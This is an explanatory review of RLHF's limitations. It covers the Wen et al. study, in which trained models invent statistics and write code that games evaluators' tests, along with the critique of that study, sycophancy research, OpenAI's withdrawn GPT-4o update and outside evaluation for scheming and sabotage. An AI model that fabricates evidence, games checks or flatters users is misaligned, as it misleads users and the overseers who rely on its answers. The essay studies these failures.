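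These arguments show that developers can't rule out exploitation, but not that RLHF makes models worse on balance. Quality usually rises before it falls, and a developer who stops in time, collects fresh comparisons or uses several reward models can keep much of the gain. But stopping in time requires some measure of quality other than the reward. Chaudhari and colleagues make the same point formally, noting that a developer can check that the estimated reward has risen but can't check the true reward.

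### What was new

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" says that research and product teams already knew about many of these shortcomings, but that the public lacked a systematic account of them. Much of its evidence comes from the labs. OpenAI reported that about half of its InstructGPT labelers were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. Anthropic reported that 68% of the evaluators it hired were white, from an initial group that was 82% white. OpenAI also said that it chose labelers partly for how well they agreed with its researchers. Casper and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some ChatGPT models became more politically biased after RLHF, though they acknowledge that the exact cause is unclear.

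Casper and colleagues gave the labs too little credit in at least one place, where they wrote that there had been no public research on how the instructions to labelers affect the result. No one had run a controlled experiment, but Ziegler and colleagues had traced their model's copying partly to what the labelers' instructions left out, and Ouyang and colleagues had suspected that an instruction to reward humility made InstructGPT hedge.

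Besides the taxonomy, the survey contains a new description of how feedback arises. The usual model is y = f(H, x, ε), where a single human H sees an output x and gives feedback y, with some random noise ε. Casper and colleagues replace it with

y = f( v(π, x), H_j, c )

Here H_j is one person from a varied group, c is that person's situation, and v(π, x) is what the person can see of the policy π and its output. The grasping hand exploited v, and disagreement over values comes from differences between the people H_j. The formula is a useful checklist, but the survey does not turn it into a training method or test it.

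### Other critical surveys

Chaudhari and colleagues cover fewer topics but examine the reward model in more detail. They object that it averages over all labelers, so its scores may match no actual person's preferences, and they would prefer it to produce a range of scores for each answer. They also note that the score comes only at the end of an answer, which slows learning. They think researchers had put too much effort into adjusting the original design and too little into examining its assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which is more favourable to RLHF, also accepts that current methods often learn features that correlate with good feedback rather than those that cause it. Answer length in the WebGPT experiments is an example.

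In *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025) note that the 2023 taxonomy covers only the technical side of training, and they doubt that the goals of that training are well defined. They argue that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic invited inconsistency by letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and that labelers will guess what their mostly Western employers want. Labelers also judge answers out of context, while much of the harm depends on who uses a system and how.

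These criticisms are reasonable, but more detailed instructions would not necessarily help. OpenAI gave its labelers plenty of guidance and still got a model that hedged. The paper also argues that feedback training tends to make language models more complex and so harder to interpret, but this argument is weak because RLHF normally changes the values of existing parameters without adding any.

The 2024 preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, calls RLHF "woefully insufficient" for safety and describes value alignment by purely technical means as "an impossible task". The published paper is milder, calling RLHF "deeply insufficient" and a mostly technical approach "misconceived". The preprint also recommends that the field stop relying on large general-purpose models and build smaller ones for limited uses. That would make the goals easier to define but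 give up the flexibility that made assistants popular.

### How defenders of RLHF reply

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work that introduced the modern form of RLHF, described it in 2023 as a "basic solution". On this view, researchers need simple methods before they can make progress on harder problems, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Casper and colleagues quote the remark and don't dispute it, but they worry that companies will rely on RLHF without adding methods for the harder problems.

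Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had made a similar case from experience, arguing that working on real systems would reveal the most relevant problems and the best ways to solve them. They reported that their large RLHF models beat language models trained without RLHF on virtually all tests of ability, but admitted that on honesty they were "just scratching the surface". Critics mostly accept that RLHF makes models more capable but doubt that it makes them safe enough, so the test results don't resolve their objection.

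A better defence of RLHF is that the alternatives have flaws too. A hand-written reward is usually easier to exploit than a learned one, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Supervised fine-tuning also depends on fallible people, who find it easier to compare answers than to write them. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend several safeguards with different weaknesses, so that one catches what another misses. They concede that such safeguards may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning in general.

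RLHF has remained in use since the criticism. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational alignment technique and says all the leading labs use it. But the lab statements it cites date from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence of current practice.

### What companies disclose in 2026

Casper and colleagues ended with a list of details that companies should disclose to the public or to auditors. The table compares the main ones with OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2022 papers and two American state laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

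| Detail requested | In the 2022 papers | Required by SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| How the company chose and trained labelers | Mostly | No |
| Type of feedback and agreement between labelers | Yes | No |
| Reward model's loss and its treatment of disagreement | Mostly | No |
| Tests of the reward model | Yes, mainly accuracy | No |
| Tests of the policy, including for dangerous abilities | Partly | Partly, for catastrophic risks |
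| Audits, expected risks and plans for monitoring | Little | Partly |

In 2022 the labs described their labelers and reward models in some detail in research papers, whereas the New York and California laws address catastrophic risks from finished systems. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the New York law makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California also requires frameworks, and incident reports within 15 days. A company can comply with both laws without revealing who judged its model's answers or what the reward model learned from them.

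Outside testing has a similar focus. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company gives independent evaluators early versions of its models. For GPT-5, they examined abilities such as working autonomously for long periods, deceiving people and carrying out cyberattacks. System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, include some of this work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists the firm's July 2026 assessment of strategic deception, scheming and sabotage for the GPT-5.6 system card. The page also lists an article titled "We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments".

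Outside evaluators have started to see more than the finished model. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a non-profit evaluator, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about abilities and monitoring. The materials listed do not include preference data or reward models.

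Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the team has company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require it to remove information in narrow categories, including model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

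This kind of access could in principle extend to reward models and labelers' instructions, and it resembles what Casper and colleagues proposed for details too sensitive to publish. But the announcement doesn't mention reward models or labelers' instructions, and Anthropic gives training information as an example of what it may keep from the public for commercial reasons. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose staff would know what to look for because they rebuilt OpenAI's 2019 code.

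Neither state law requires an assessor to examine preference data, so whether it does depends on what it negotiates with the company. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will be able to watch models develop during training, but that nobody has yet set standards for what information they should have or how they should report their findings.

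## Whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing

In 2023, Casper and colleagues argued that RLHF rewards answers that people mistakenly approve of, but they had little evidence of this from language models. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF training. The lead authors were at Tsinghua University and the University of California, Berkeley. Three of the nine authors worked at Anthropic, so the study is only partly independent of the labs.

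### Two tasks with known answers

In the reading task, the model gets a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, a question and two possible answers. It picks an answer and writes an argument for it. In the programming task, it writes a Python program to solve a problem from the APPS benchmark. The program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that problem, of which there are 34 on average.

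The team fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on example answers and then trained them with PPO, using three different rewards:

- **Reading, task-specific:** a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments.
- **Reading, general:** a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes.
- **Programming:** a reward of 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with only 2.4 simple tests on average.

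Thirty-five freelancers then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Reading, task-specific | Reading, general | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
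| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points.

With the general reward, accepted wrong answers account for almost the whole increase in approval. Approval rose by 9.4 points, evaluators' errors rose by 7.4 points, and correct answers fell by 1.8 points. Approved answers plus evaluators' errors minus correct answers equals twice the accepted wrong answers, because everything else cancels. That total rose by 9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8 = 18.6 points, so accepted wrong answers rose by 9.3 points.

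Evaluators were as careful after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the RLHF programs than on the earlier ones. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correctness alone. Correctness improved, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after training on the flawed rewards. The flaws in the reward, rather than PPO itself, therefore seem to have led people to accept more wrong answers.

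The RLHF model's wrong arguments were more consistent than the SFT model's, and its invented evidence was more relevant. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the mistake.

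Three minutes is very little time for the reading task, since most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage. Evaluators were wrong more than 40% of the time even before RLHF. The results therefore apply best to people who can't properly check what they approve. That describes many users who vote on chatbot answers, but not the WebGPT labelers, who spent about ten minutes on each comparison.

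### What the models did not receive

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this experiment but found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the ICLR 2026 conference. At first their runs matched the original training results, with the reward rising and accuracy falling slightly. But each trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The SFT model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

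The program cut each story to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story. It therefore could not check an argument against the text, and the policy usually could not find the right answer, so the policy could learn little except how to sound plausible.

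Wen and colleagues replied that these limits were intentional, because people with little time can't check long articles either. They noted that human judges in an earlier study had also worked without the full story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader could therefore easily assume the list was abbreviated.

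Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward experiment with a newer Llama model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen from about 52% to 50% in the original experiment. (An appendix to the post gives the rise as 36% to 70%.) With the new model and the reasoning but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell.

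This is strong evidence against the original finding that training on Arena votes leaves correctness unchanged. It doesn't test the other finding, that the training makes wrong answers more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues ran no human study. A policy that is right more often could still be more persuasive when it is wrong. Suppose wrong answers fell from 51% to 28%, while the share of them that people accept rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original study. People would then accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers instead of 24, even though they would catch a smaller share of the mistakes.

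Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two set-ups. The task-specific reward model also lacked the story, so its results are open to the same objection. The programming result is more credible. Its reward agreed with human verdicts nearly as well as people agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). However, the experiment truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The reward also came from two fixed tests rather than a learned model of human preferences, so this is RLHF only in a loose sense.

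None of the three rewards looks much like those used in production. OpenAI says it combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. When a developer checks correctness separately, the model has less reward to gain from a persuasive wrong answer. This helps less with personal advice and other questions that have no answer key.

### Anthropic's studies of sycophancy

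A model can also win approval by agreeing with the user. Ethan Perez of Anthropic, who co-wrote the 2024 study, had earlier led the company's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). It found sycophancy in RLHF models when users introduced themselves as holding a particular view, for example on politics or philosophy.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), also written mostly at Anthropic, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on more realistic tasks. All five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user suggested a wrong answer, even tentatively.

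The team then looked for a cause in Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a regression estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

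Claude 2's reward model had a similar weakness. The team had it score different replies to 266 popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive, sycophantic reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply won 45% of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

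Optimizing answers against the reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes as its reinforcement learning progressed. But using the same reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues measured. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed.

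### When agreement earns more reward

These results left the mechanism unclear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calls the existing evidence mostly observational and says it often doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises the first paper's theory as saying that RLHF amplifies sycophancy if the starting model's answers that endorse the user's view already tend to score higher.

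A small difference in reward score can greatly change how often a model agrees with false claims. Suppose a user makes a false claim, the SFT model agrees with it 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 more than every correction. With β at 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4, and agrees 76% of the time. If corrections scored 0.1 more instead, it would agree only about 5% of the time. RLHF can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which kind of answer the reward model scores higher.

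*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a constraint that stops agreement from rising during training and otherwise keeps the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because comparisons can't fully separate a better answer from a more agreeable one.

That conclusion is too strong if some ways of collecting preferences don't favour undeserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared three datasets. For each dataset, the table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

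| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in Anthropic's data is for agreement with valid claims. Arena's voters also favoured agreement when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, but Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, did not. The preference seems to depend a good deal on who judges the answers and what they think their job is. The Meta team did not train models on these datasets, so it is unclear how far the differences would carry over to a trained model.

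Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that sycophancy can enter training without human labelers. They had Claude write scoring instructions that told an LLM judge to value qualities such as supportiveness. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After GRPO training, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the judge emphasised such values and in 36.9% when it emphasised their opposites. The effect is small, even though the team picked values likely to produce it.

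### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In the clearest public case of approval misleading a developer, the approval came from users instead of paid labelers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

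OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". On this account, one reward had been limiting sycophancy and another encouraged it, which fits the theory that training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers score higher.

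OpenAI's tests failed in a similar way to the evaluators in the 2024 study. Its usual evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update. Its release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI could see that something was wrong by the end of the first weekend, because flattery is easier to notice than a subtle error in a program.

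OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, not an experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI did not publish a version trained without the ratings. Memory alone can increase inappropriate agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a matching profile of the user directly before a question, such agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

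Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in real products. They question how often the same thing happens with hired annotators, who don't receive the advice themselves and can follow instructions to check it.

### Less varied answers

RLHF can also have effects that are visible only across many answers. Robert Kirk and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs better than supervised fine-tuning did, but made their outputs less varied.

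Win rates don't measure the loss of variety because a judge sees only one answer from each model at a time. Suppose an SFT model writes five different plots equally often when asked for a story, and RLHF trains it to write only the most popular one. If judges prefer that plot to each of the others 60% of the time, the new policy's win rate is 58%, counting identical plots as half a win. The score shows an improvement even though four of the five plots have disappeared. Researchers have to sample many answers to the same prompt and compare them to detect this loss.

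A win rate can also fail to show the better performance on unfamiliar inputs if all the test prompts resemble the training data. A single win rate may therefore leave out both a benefit and a cost.

### Comparing base and chat models

Many outsiders study the effects of RLHF by comparing a released base model with its chat version. The difference includes everything the developer did after pretraining. OpenAI, for example, describes fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources.

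Comparing only a base model with the final model can make RLHF appear to have the opposite of its real effect. Suppose a base model agrees with false claims 20% of the time, its SFT version 45%, and the final model, after RLHF, 35%. Someone who has only the first and last versions would see sycophancy rise by 15 points and might blame RLHF, which lowered it by 10.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested how well Llama 3.1 models forecast simulated epidemics, in which cases grow exponentially and later fall, from the early part of each one. The chat version's error was at least ten times the base version's on 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and on 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. This effect did not appear on series that grew in a straight line. The comparison holds the model family and size fixed, but Merrill and colleagues note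 that it "bundles RLHF with broader post-training". The chat models' overconfidence about growth could come from training on example answers, preference training or both.

To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers need the model as it was just before that stage, but developers often release only the base and finished versions. Anthropic could track sycophancy through Claude 2's reinforcement learning because it had the intermediate versions.

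Outsiders can avoid the problem by training their own models. Wen and colleagues did this, so they knew exactly how their two versions differed, but critics could question whether the training resembled a lab's. Wen and colleagues also released the SFT model, which let Chandna and colleagues see that the habit of answering B began before any reinforcement learning, so RLHF could not have been its original cause.
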